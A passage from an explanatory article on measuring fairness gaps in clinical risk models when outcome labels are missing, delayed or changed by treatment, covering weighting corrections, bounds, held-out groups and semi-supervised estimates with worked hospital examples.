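| Positive predictive value | 40%, 35% | 40%, 35% | 38%, 24.5% |
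| Share with the disease | 10%, 10% | 13%, 18% | 8.8%, 5.5% |

Leaving out unlabelled patients greatly inflates the false positive rate in Group B, because most of the healthy patients whom the model correctly left unflagged have no label. Positive predictive value stays correct because it concerns only flagged patients, and the labelled ones are typical of the rest. If doctors chose which flagged patients to test based on symptoms or history, predictive values would be biased too, as de Groot and colleagues point out. Similarly, calibration stays correct at each level of predicted risk only if nothing except the score affects who gets a label.

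Recording unlabelled patients as negative removes most of the error in the false positive rate, because the hidden cases are few compared with the 900 healthy patients in each group. It doesn't change the true positive rate, which depends only on recorded cases. It also distorts positive predictive value, widening the gap from 5 points to 13.5. An auditor using this record would wrongly conclude that the model serves Group B better by one measure and much worse by another.

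Incomplete labels also distort measures of calibration. Suppose the model correctly predicts an average risk of 10% in each group, but the record shows the disease in only 5.5% of Group B patients. Recalibrating the model separately for each group on these labels would nearly halve the predicted risks in Group B, and the model would then miss more cases in that group.

An experiment on mammograms shows how much damage false negatives in the record can do when staff use them to set an alert threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognize dense breast tissue. They relabelled dense images as not dense for 30% of the patients in one density category whose images came from the most common brand of scanner. They then set the threshold so that the model flagged 10% of non-dense images in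 a separate validation set.

The model recognized 90% of dense images from that brand when the validation set was labelled correctly, but only 52% when it had the same errors as the training data. The mislabelled images counted as false positives when the model recognized them as dense, so the threshold had to rise to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%.

The harm does not always appear as a gap. The researchers also split the images into three groups at random and mislabelled patients in only one. With the flawed validation set, the true positive rate fell from about 91% to 83% in all three groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the harm. As with undertesting, no gap appears when the model cannot tell the groups apart. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) reports similar experiments,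 and in such cases even the overall decline was too small to detect.

Flawed labels can make a growing gap appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in images, including face photographs, after deliberately corrupting the outlines used as labels. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the real gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

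### Checking unflagged patients in a cheaper way

Some hospitals and researchers fill in missing labels with a less reliable check, such as a phone call. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who passed were supposed to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days and came back for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. The original analysis treated both checks as equally reliable.

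By chance, 181 patients who had passed the test received an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone who passed. The estimated chance that a patient who passed had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that doctors wanted. They advise reporting accuracy separately for each kind of check. In a fairness audit, this matters most when one group is more likely to receive the weaker check.

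### Waiting longer

The simplest remedy is to wait until more labels arrive. Both groups should have the same follow-up window, because otherwise the hospital may compare labels that have had longer to arrive in one group with early labels in the other. This could happen if a clinic that mainly serves Group B started using the model later. But equal windows are not enough, as the example shows: both groups had 90 days, and the measured gap was still in the wrong direction.

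The window has to be long enough for missed cases in the slower group to be found. Suppose that after a year the record contains every flagged case, 90% of the missed cases in Group A, and 80% of those in Group B. The apparent true positive rates are then 81.6% (80 of 98) and 74.5% (70 of 94). The hospital now sees that Group B is worse served, but the gap appears to be about 7 points instead of 10.

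Waiting works only if the labels eventually arrive. If 40% of Group B's missed patients are never tested, the group's apparent rate stays at 80% (70 of 88) and the measured gap stays at 2 points. The hospital can recalculate the rates for the same patients every few months to check whether they have stabilized. But they may be stable only because labels have stopped arriving, and some may still be missing.

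The information that places patients in groups can also be late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that race was recorded late for nearly three out of four patients in a nationwide American health dataset. The delays varied by race. They distorted early national estimates of health disparities only slightly, but the effect varied more between states and between practices. A single hospital therefore cannot assume that the distortion in its own estimates is small.

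### Weighting the labels that have arrived

Inverse-probability weighting lets a hospital correct the gap without waiting. It counts each labelled patient more heavily the less likely such a patient was to have a label. If only one in five patients of a certain kind has a label, each of them counts as five. The estimate is

TPR = Σ (flagged × *D*/π) / Σ (*D*/π),

where the sums run over labelled patients, *D* is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 otherwise, and π is the patient's probability of having a label. Applied to the example, this gives:

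- Group A: 76/0.95 = 80 flagged cases and 12/0.60 = 20 missed cases, so the true positive rate is 80%.
- Group B: 49/0.70 = 70 flagged cases and 6/0.20 = 30 missed cases, so the true positive rate is 70%.

Begg and Greenes's correction gives the same answer with a different calculation. In Group B, 6 of the 160 labelled patients whom the model did not flag have the disease, or 3.75%. Applying that percentage to all 800 unflagged patients gives 30 missed cases.

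In practice, the chance of having a label depends on more than the group and the flag. It may also depend on symptoms, insurance or the clinic, so the hospital has to estimate it with a statistical model, which may be wrong. Suppose the hospital believes that 40% of Group B's unflagged patients have labels when the real figure is 20%. Weighting then gives estimates of only 15 missed cases and a true positive rate of 82%.

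A doubly robust estimate offers some protection by using a second model, which predicts each patient's probability of disease, ρ. An unlabelled patient counts as ρ cases, and a labelled patient counts as *D*/π − ρ(1 − π)/π. If the hospital uses the wrong figure of 40% for π but the correct disease rate of 3.75%, the 160 labelled patients contribute 15 − 9 = 6 missed cases and the 640 unlabelled patients contribute 24, which gives the correct total of 30. Alonzo recommends this approach because it works if either model is right.

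Another option is multiple imputation. A program fills in each missing label several times using data from similar patients, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. De Groot and colleagues recommend some correction even when few labels are missing, because those few may belong to very unusual patients.

### When weighting fails

All these corrections assume that labels are missing at random. Despite the name, this allows labelling to depend on anything in the record, such as the group, the flag or the patient's age. But among patients with the same record, those with the disease must be as likely to have a label as those without it. The corrections also assume overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being labelled. The table shows what happens to the weighted estimate for Group B when these assumptions fail among its unflagged patients.

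| Which unflagged patients have labels | Weighted estimate for Group B | Apparent gap with Group A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all patients, regardless of disease | 70% (correct) | 10 points |
| 20% of those with the disease, 10% of those without | 55% | 25 points |
| 40% of one half, who include 10 of the 30 missed cases, and none of the other half | 78% | 2 points |
| None | Cannot be calculated | Unknown |

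In the second row, doctors notice symptoms that never reach the record and test the patients who look ill. The right weight for a missed case is still 1/0.20, but the hospital does not know who has the disease, so it can only calculate the share of all unflagged patients who have labels. That share is 10.4%, so each missed case counts almost twice as much as it should.

The third row is more worrying. Half of the unflagged patients are never tested, perhaps because they cannot get to a clinic that offers the test, and this half contains two-thirds of the missed cases. The problem does not show in the totals, because 20% of unflagged patients have labels, as in the first row. The hospital can discover it only if something on record, such as the clinic or the type of insurance, identifies the patients who are never tested. Weighting cannot make up for these patients, because none of them has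 a label, but the hospital can then calculate the rate for everyone else and state whom the result excludes.

A heart study shows how uncertain a correction can be. Alonzo reanalysed data on 487 people with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Only 78 of them then had angiography, the definitive test for narrowed arteries. They included 62.5% of the people with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the 78, the scan appeared to catch 74% of cases. After the Begg and Greenes correction, the estimate was 24%.

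The corrected figure comes from 28 people who had angiography despite a negative scan. Fifteen of them had the disease, so the method assumes that 54% of all 407 people with negative scans had it too. That assumption is hard to believe if doctors chose those 28 because something else worried them. The true figure could well be far from both 74% and 24%.

### A few patients can decide the result

Even if both assumptions hold, the corrected rate may depend on very few people. In Group B it depends on six missed cases, each of which counts as five. If each of the 30 missed cases has a 20% chance of being on record, the hospital will usually have records of between 2 and 10 of them. The corrected true positive rate would be 88% with two recorded cases and 58% with ten, if everything else stayed the same.

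Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, studied this problem using simulated screening programmes. In one example with 500 participants, changing the number of confirmed missed cases from two to one raised the corrected true positive rate from 77% to 87%. In a larger simulation, 5,000 people had a screening test with an AUC of 0.75, and 10% of them had the definitive test. The corrected AUC was about right on average, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which is roughly the precision of a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

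They also re-examined a published result for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. They estimated that one more missed cancer among men with low PSA levels would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. A single biopsy could therefore make a measured performance gap between age groups appear or disappear.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes an even more extreme case. The 403 men in the study had three screening tests for prostate cancer, and any man with at least one positive result was offered a biopsy. Of the 221 men negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, after a computer program flagged something on his scan. The Begg and Greenes method would apply this one man's result to the other 220.

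Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people with negative results. With random selection, the hospital knows the labelling rate, and that rate doesn't depend on who is ill. Randomly testing 20% of Group B's unflagged patients would mean testing 160 people to find about six missed cases. That may be impossible to justify when the definitive test is a biopsy or another risky procedure.

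### Patients who are still in follow-up

Some labels are missing only because the follow-up window is still open. Suppose the model predicts whether a patient will be diagnosed within a year. At the review, half of Group B's patients have had a full year of follow-up, and the other half, scored more recently, have had six months. The table shows the 100 patients in Group B who will be diagnosed within a year of being scored.

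| Time of diagnosis | Flagged cases | Missed cases | Share of patients followed that long | Flagged cases on record | Missed cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 60 | 10 | 100% | 60 | 10 |
| Months 7–12 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 5 | 10 |

Using every diagnosis on record gives a true positive rate of 76% (65 of 85), which is too high because flagged patients tend to be diagnosed earlier. The hospital could get the correct rate of 70% by using only patients with a full year of follow-up, but that leaves 50 cases instead of 85.

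Survival methods, developed for studies in which some patients have not yet had the outcome, can use all 85 diagnoses. *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* describes one that weights each diagnosis by 1/*S*(*T*), where *S*(*T*) is the probability that a patient is still in follow-up at the time of diagnosis, *T*. Here, diagnoses from the second half of the year count double, which gives 60 + 10 = 70 flagged cases and 10 + 20 = 30 missed ones.

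This method assumes that how long a patient stays in follow-up is unrelated to the patient's risk. The assumption is reasonable when follow-up is short only because the prediction was recent, provided the mix of patients has not changed. It fails if patients stop coming because they are too ill to travel or have lost their insurance. If this happens at different rates in the two groups, the hospital should at least estimate *S* separately for each.

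Survival methods do not help with patients who are never tested. In the original example, every patient had completed 90 days of follow-up, so every weight would be 1 and the rates would still be 86% and 89%. The method treats a patient who completes follow-up without a diagnosis as free of the disease. That works well for deaths, which are nearly always recorded, but badly for cancers, which can go undiagnosed when patients are not tested.

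Some diseases are detected only at scheduled check-ups, so the hospital knows that the disease developed between two visits but not exactly when. *Time-Dependent Predictive Accuracy Metrics in the Context of Interval Censoring* adapts the weights to this situation. One of its methods uses only patients whose disease is known to have progressed within the period of interest. A group that attends fewer check-ups has longer intervals between visits, so it would contribute fewer such patients.

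### Bounds when the labelling rates are unknown

If the hospital cannot defend any assumption about the missing labels, it can still calculate the lowest and highest true positive rates consistent with its data. In Group B, 60 flagged and 640 unflagged patients have no label. The rate is lowest if all 60 are healthy and all 640 have the disease, which gives 49/(49 + 6 + 640) = 7%. It is highest if all 60 have the disease and all 640 are healthy, which gives (49 + 60)/(49 + 60 + 6) = 95%.

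The bounds are this wide only because the data can establish little without further assumptions. The table shows how they narrow as the hospital assumes more.

| Assumption about unlabelled patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19–88% | 7–95% |
| A disease registry shows that each group has 100 cases in total | 76–86% | 49–94% |
| They have the disease at most twice, and at least half, as often as labelled patients with the same flag | 74–84% | 52–83% |
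| As above, but by a factor of at most 1.4 | 77–82% | 62–77% |
| They have the disease exactly as often as labelled patients with the same flag | 80% | 70% |

The last row is the assumption behind weighting, and the rows above it relax that assumption by a stated amount. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) take this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They limit how far the outcome rate can differ between people with and without labels who otherwise look the same, and they report a "breakdown" level, the smallest difference that could make a gap disappear. They tested the method on loan applications at an Australian bank, where the outcome, default, is known only for applicants who received a loan.

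In the example, the breakdown factor is about 1.4. At that factor, the lowest possible rate for Group A and the highest possible rate for Group B are both 77%. A difference of that size is plausible when doctors choose whom to test, so the labels available on day 90 are not enough to establish which group is worse served. This reading is cautious because it allows the unlabelled patients to differ in opposite directions in the two groups. If they differ by the same factor and in the same direction, Group B remains worse served even at a factor of two, though possibly by only half a percentage point.

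Bounds are also possible when the record does not distinguish untested patients from healthy ones. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived them for crime, where an offence that leads to no arrest looks the same in the data as no offence. If *h* is the share of all patients who are hidden cases, and *f* and *m* are the shares who are recorded cases that the model flagged and missed, the true positive rate lies between

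*f*/(*f* + *m* + *h*) and (*f* + *h*)/(*f* + *m* + *h*).

The lower limit applies if the model missed every hidden case, and the upper limit if it flagged them all. The recorded rate is too high if the model is worse at catching hidden cases than recorded ones, which seems likely in medicine because a flag often leads to the test that reveals the case.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their bounds to the COMPAS data. They assumed that White defendants really reoffended as often as the record showed for Black defendants, but that some of the White defendants' offences never led to an arrest. Even with equal reoffending rates, the gaps in error rates were larger than the recorded ones under most assumptions about which White defendants had the hidden offences. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis and finds that the range of possible values depends greatly on whether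 true cases go unrecorded or healthy people are recorded as cases.

A decision is sometimes possible even when the bounds are wide. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a different algorithm would be better whatever the missing labels turn out to be. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each group, and fairness by the difference between the groups in the share flagged. If the data rule out the current algorithm as the best available trade-off between the two, their method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. A hospital could then justify changing its model without knowing the true size of the gap.

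## What happens to the labels when clinicians act on the model's predictions?

A clinician who acts on a prediction can change the outcome that the label records. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, a nurse visits the patient at home, and the patient stays well. A monitoring program counts the warning as a false alarm, although the patient might have returned without the visit. Waiting longer does not help, because no label is late or missing.

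Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, call this effect outcome performativity, meaning that a prediction helps cause the outcome it was about. In medicine, this usually happens through an interfering intervention, such as the home visit.

### How unequal treatment creates a false gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the model flags 200 in each group. Without home visits, 80 flagged and 20 unflagged patients in each group would return to hospital. Visits halve the number of returns among patients who receive them. The groups differ only in how often flagged patients get a visit.

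| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get a visit | 150 of 200 (75%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Returns that the visits prevent | 30 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who return | 50 | 70 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 25% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value without visits | 40% | 40% |
| Measured true positive rate | 50 of 70 = 71% | 70 of 90 = 78% |
| True positive rate without visits | 80% | 80% |

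The model appears to work worse for Group A on both measures, when in fact it works equally well and Group A gets more help. If staff choose whom to visit without regard to risk among flagged patients, then

measured PPV = PPV without treatment × (1 − *c* × *e*),

where *c* is the share of flagged patients who get the treatment and *e* is the share of outcomes it prevents. A false gap therefore also appears if both groups get equally many visits but the visits work better in one of them.

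Unequal treatment can also hide a real gap. If only 57 of Group B's flagged patients would have returned without a visit, the group's actual positive predictive value would be 28.5%, more than 11 points below Group A's. But the measured value would be about 25% in both groups. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warn that a discriminatory model can pass a fairness check for this reason.

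The distortion also changes over time. If nurses come to trust the alerts and raise Group A's visit rate from 25% to 75%, the group's measured positive predictive value falls from 35% to 25%, which looks like fairness drift even though only the nurses' behavior has changed.

Retraining on these labels can turn the false gap into a real one. Suppose every flagged patient had the same 40% risk, and the hospital retrains the model using inputs that distinguish the groups. The new model predicts a 25% risk for Group A and a 35% risk for Group B. If the alert threshold is 30%, Group A's patients no longer trigger alerts, so they lose their visits, and 80 of them return to hospital instead of 50.

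### Outcomes with and without treatment

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each patient has two: *Y*⁰ is the outcome without treatment and *Y*¹ the outcome with it. If *T* is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, the recorded label is

*Y* = *T* × *Y*¹ + (1 − *T*) × *Y*⁰.

The hospital sees only one of the two outcomes for any patient. Wastvedt and colleagues use *Y*⁰ to judge a model, because the purpose of the prediction is to find patients who would come to harm without help. For a group *g*, their two error rates are

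false positive rate = P(flagged | *Y*⁰ = 0, group *g*)

false negative rate = P(not flagged | *Y*⁰ = 1, group *g*).

The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate. In the example, it is 20% in both groups.

Correcting a model to equalize the recorded rates can make the rates in terms of *Y*⁰ unequal. In an example from *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), both groups started with a false negative rate of 50% in terms of *Y*⁰, averaged over the predicted scores, but their recorded rates were 58% and 56%. After a standard correction to the recorded rates, one group's rate in terms of *Y*⁰ rose to 58% and no longer matched the other's.

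"Counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature. Wastvedt and colleagues ask what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. Other researchers ask what the model would have predicted if the patient had belonged to a different group. *FairLogue* (2026), a software toolkit for clinical models, uses error rates from the first approach but compares them as if patients' group had changed while their treatment and other characteristics stayed the same. Wastvedt and colleagues avoid such comparisons because the assumptions behind a hypothetical change of race or gender are hard to justify. The first meaning is the relevant one for a hospital whose problem is that treatment changes labels.

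### Adjusting for the chance of treatment

The weighting method for missing labels also works here if untreated patients are used to represent treated ones. Each untreated patient counts as 1/(1 − π) patients, where π is the chance that a similar patient gets treatment. In Group A, 20 of the 50 flagged patients without a visit returned to hospital. Each counts as four, giving 80 returns among 200 patients. In Group B, 60 of 150 such patients returned, and each counts as one and a third, which also gives 80 returns among 200. Both groups then have the correct positive predictive value of 40%.

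Weighting has the same weaknesses here as with missing labels. If nurses visit the patients who look frail, but the record does not show frailty, the 50 unvisited patients in Group A might include only 10 who would return. The weighted estimate would then be 20%, half the true figure.

If every flagged patient gets a visit, there are no untreated flagged patients left to weight. This becomes more likely as a model improves, since staff have more reason to follow its predictions.

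### Three standards and two kinds of data

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, compared several ways of monitoring a hypothetical model for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model gives each patient two risks, one with anti-nausea medicine and one without. The researchers considered three standards that a hospital could hold it to:

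- **Average performance.** Positive and negative predictive values stay above set minimums. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome.
- **Performance in named subgroups.** The same values stay above a minimum in each subgroup that the hospital has listed.
- **No overconfidence.** The predicted risk is not more extreme than the true risk, beyond a small tolerance, for any kind of patient.

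For a patient with characteristics *x* and treatment *a*, the third standard requires

*s* × [predicted risk − P(*Y*ᵃ = 1 | *x*)] ≤ δ,

where *s* is 1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 otherwise, and δ is the tolerance. A prediction of 90% fails if the true risk is 80%, and a prediction of 10% fails if the true risk is 20%.

The second standard sets a minimum for each group but does not limit the gap between groups. With minimums of 80%, a model could pass with 95% in one group and 81% in another. The third standard allows predictions that err towards 50%, so a model passes if it predicts a 20% risk for patients whose true risk is 10%. For an uncommon outcome, a model could therefore meet the standard while producing far too many false alarms for a group.

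A hospital can check each standard with observational data from ordinary care or with data from patients whose treatment it has randomized.

| Standard | With data from ordinary care | With randomized treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The record must include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of either treatment. The hospital first needs a period to learn clinicians' habits. | The hospital knows each patient's chance of treatment. |
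| Named subgroups | As above, though the hospital can give less weight to subgroups that nearly always get the same treatment, or drop them. | As above, but the hospital must also estimate each subgroup's initial performance. |
| No overconfidence | The record must include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. | No assumption about how clinicians choose. |

Dropping a subgroup makes the statistics easier, but a fairness check that does so has to name the patients it leaves out.

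The third standard requires less because it compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the treatment that patient actually received. For example, if the predicted risk of vomiting after medicine is 10% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, each patient who vomits adds 0.88 to a running total and each one who does not subtracts 0.12. If the true risk is 10%, the total changes by an average of −0.02 per patient. If the true risk rises to 20%, the average change is +0.08, so the total climbs towards an alarm.

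Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues then simulated a change at the 500th patient that shifted the risk under one of the two treatments by 10 or 20 percentage points in 40% of patients. They set the alarm limits so that each method had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

Checking for overconfidence detected the changes most often and soonest, followed by checking named subgroups. The advantage was larger for smaller changes. Tracking average performance was the least powerful of the adjusted methods when the risk changed among patients who got the medicine. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment performed poorly.

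Randomization sped up detection when the risk changed under the treatment that clinicians seldom chose, but slowed it when the risk changed under the usual treatment. The simulation's settings explain why. If the medicine lowered a patient's predicted risk by 50 points, the simulated clinicians gave it 95% of the time, while the randomized program gave it 73% of the time. An untreated patient like this counts as 21 patients in the clinicians' data and about 4 in the randomized data, so a few such patients can change the estimate from the clinicians' data much more.

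These results favor the overconfidence check, but the test was easy in some respects. One of the two monitored subgroups was exactly the one whose risk changed. The researchers also assumed that the hospital knew clinicians' treatment habits almost perfectly and saw every outcome immediately. They left delayed outcomes to future work, so the simulation does not show how treatment effects and label delay combine.

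### Watching only untreated patients

Most risk models predict a single risk for each patient, not a separate risk under each treatment. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose monitoring these models using only the patients who receive standard care, and comparing outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk.

This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same score would have done equally well without treatment. The second is that any difference between them stays constant over time. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have a true risk of 20%, but those left untreated have a risk of 15% because clinicians treat the frailer ones. If the true risk rises to 30% and the untreated patients' risk rises to 25%, the hospital still sees the ten-point increase.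 It could likewise detect a widening gap between two groups without knowing the gap's true size, provided the difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant within each group.

Clinicians' habits may change. The paper cites TREWS, a sepsis warning system, where clinicians' responses to alerts depended on their earlier experience with it. In one simulation, clinicians began to rely on an unrecorded sign just as the model deteriorated, and the method's power fell by 30%.

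The researchers also tested models that a program retrained as new patients arrived. The target false-alarm rate was again 10%.

| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, no deterioration | Too many false alarms with a small starting sample, but about 10% with a large one |
| Retrained logistic regression, stable patient population | Alarms in about 10% of runs when tracking changes in risk, and 16% when tracking changes in log odds |
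| Retrained boosted trees, stable patient population | Alarms in 19% and 24% of runs |
| Large change in risk, with retraining | Median alarm 80 patients later than without retraining |
| Small change in risk, with retraining | Alarms in fewer than half of runs |

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did not stay well calibrated despite retraining, so some of their extra alarms were correct. Retraining sometimes fixed the problem before the chart could detect it, so later alarms are not always a drawback.

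In one version of the simulation, clinicians relied heavily on the model and treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. If clinicians follow alerts more closely for one group of patients, deterioration could stay hidden longer in that group.

The researchers also applied the method to records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea medicines. The chart for a fixed model began to climb in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised an alarm late that year. The hospital's use of the medicines and its mix of patients had both changed, so the researchers could not identify the cause from the alarm. They did not compare demographic groups.

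### Randomizing some responses

If a hospital cannot defend assumptions about how clinicians choose which patients to treat, it can randomize that choice for some patients. In the home-visit example, nurses could give each flagged patient in both groups a 50% chance of a visit and still make 200 visits in total. About 40 of the 100 unvisited patients in each group would return to hospital, giving the correct positive predictive value of 40% for both groups.

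This lottery does not necessarily increase total harm. Under the original arrangement, 50 flagged patients in Group A and 70 in Group B return to hospital. Under the lottery, 60 return in each group, so the total is still 120. But if nurses can tell which patients would benefit most, their choices prevent more readmissions than the lottery would.

Randomization is therefore easiest to defend when a treatment is scarce or when clinicians disagree about whether it helps. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that hospitals may accept randomization for postoperative nausea, which is unpleasant but not life-threatening. Randomization can also be weighted toward the recommended treatment, as it was in the simulation.

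A different experiment tests whether alerts change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions to cases at random, before anyone trains a model, and compare the outcomes. The approximate number of cases needed for each prediction is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after a negative and a positive prediction. Random predictions would be hard to justify in a clinic, since some healthy patients would get warnings and some ill ones would not. A milder version would show or suppress alerts at random among patients whom a working model flags.

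In Group A, alerts lower the rate of return from 40% to 25%, so the formula gives 75 patients with an alert and 75 without. In Group B, alerts lower it from 40% to 35%, and the formula gives 720 of each. With these sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, because a typical result barely reaches significance. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes roughly twice as many patients. A hospital could easily confirm that alerts change the labels in Group A but miss the effect in Group B, simply because staff there seldom act on the alerts.

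In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, even 10,000 cases per prediction were not enough to detect an effect when the two outcome rates were nearly equal. The basic test also assumes that predictions affect all patients alike. If alerts helped one group and harmed another, the effects could cancel out in a test that combined the groups.

### Withholding alerts from a small group

A hospital can also keep a held-out group of randomly chosen patients whose clinicians never see the score. These patients can still get any treatment that a clinician thinks they need. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposed this mainly to provide clean data for retraining, but it can support monitoring too. For monitoring, the software has to calculate and store the held-out patients' scores without displaying them. Patients whose scores clinicians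 saw but chose not to act on can't replace this group, because the clinicians didn't choose them at random.

A held-out group removes the effect of the alerts but not other inequalities in care. Suppose that, without alerts, clinicians still arrange visits for 40% of high-risk patients in Group A and 10% in Group B. The measured positive predictive values would be 32% and 38%, a false gap of 6 percentage points. The hospital would still have to adjust for treatment to remove this gap.

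Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how many women should go without a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, so that their data can be used to update it. A larger group makes the next version of the score more accurate, but more women go without the current one. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best group size was 10,271 (2.6%) by one method and 13,313 by another. These figures are only indicative, because the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size, and because aspirin cuts risk to 37% of its original level in their formula but to 63% in the trial they cite.

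A held-out group large enough for retraining may be far too small for a fairness check. Pre-eclampsia occurs in about 2.4% of pregnancies, so a group of 10,271 women would include about 250 cases. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population would have about 25 cases, compared with the 179 needed to detect a ten-point gap in the earlier hospital example. The hospital would have to hold out far more women from the subgroup, and those women would bear more of the risk.

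### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, set out the main objection to hold-out sets. Clinical trials usually depend on uncertainty about which treatment is better. If a score is known to help, withholding it may harm patients, and if it does not help, the hospital has no reason to use it. Patients may also expect their doctor to use every available tool, and most would not know that the hospital had withheld one.

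The alternatives to a held-out group also cause harm. Retraining on altered labels can lower the predicted risk of the patients whom treatment protects, and a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from a well-sized held-out group grows with population size *N* as *N*^(2/3), while the harm from the alternatives they considered grows at least in proportion to *N*. In a population 1,000 times as large, the harm would be about 100 times as great with a held-out group and at least 1,000 times as great without one.

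That argument concerns the whole population and does not address a doctor's duty to an individual patient. Chislett and colleagues therefore distinguish between uses. They think a held-out group could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year, because family doctors have time and other information to act on. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need immediate treatment. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the method hardest to use where missed warnings do the most harm.

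Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and some groups volunteer less often. Choosing whole clinics at random gives patients at the same clinic the same care and prevents doctors from applying what they have learned from the scores to held-out patients. But if most of Group B attends one clinic, nearly all of the group could be assigned to have the score, or nearly all to go without it.

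*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performativity, describes held-out groups as hard to implement for models that predict readmission or death, and points to monitoring with existing data as an alternative. Health systems can also introduce a model in stages, at clinics chosen in random order, as a Welsh trial did with a score for emergency admissions. Clinics still waiting for the model serve as the comparison group, and no patient loses a tool already in use. The comparison ends once every clinic has the model, so it cannot reveal a fairness gap that opens later.

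## Can a small labelled sample be combined with unlabelled records?

Yes, provided that the patients to be labelled are chosen at random. Experts review a few hundred records, and the hospital calculates how often patients with each score have the condition. It then applies those rates to the thousands of unreviewed patients. The result is called a semi-supervised estimate. This approach suits conditions that an expert can recognize from an image or a patient's notes, but it cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

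Measuring a fairness gap from labels alone can require a very large labelled sample. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) describes a model with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group makes up 20% of patients, and 20% of each group have the condition. An auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled patients to have a 95% chance of measuring the five-point gap to within one point.

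### How unlabelled records correct a sample

Suppose Group 2 from the invented model has 10,000 patients, and experts review 200 of them at random.

| Predicted risk | Alert? | All patients | Reviewed | Reviewed patients with the condition | Estimated cases among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 500 | 15 | 9 (60%) | 300 |
| 20% | Yes | 1,500 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 300 |
| 5% | No | 8,000 | 160 | 8 (5%) | 400 |
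| All | | 10,000 | 200 | 22 | 1,000 |

Among the reviewed patients alone, the true positive rate is 14 of 22, or 64%. But the sample happens to contain 15 patients with the highest score, when a typical sample of 200 would contain 10. The hospital can correct for this because it knows every patient's score. Applying the sample's case rate at each score to all 10,000 patients gives 1,000 cases, 600 of them flagged, which is the correct rate of 60%.

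The estimate still depends on the rates the reviewers found at each score. If they had found nine cases instead of eight among the 160 unflagged patients, the estimated true positive rate would have been 57%.

### Infairness, step by step

Gao and Gronsbell developed this idea into a method called Infairness, which handles scores that can take any value. For the true positive rate, it works as follows.

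1. Write the rate in group *a* as a ratio of two averages, TPR*ₐ* = mean(*D* × *Y*) / mean(*Y*), where *D* is 1 for a flagged patient and *Y* is 1 for a patient with the condition.
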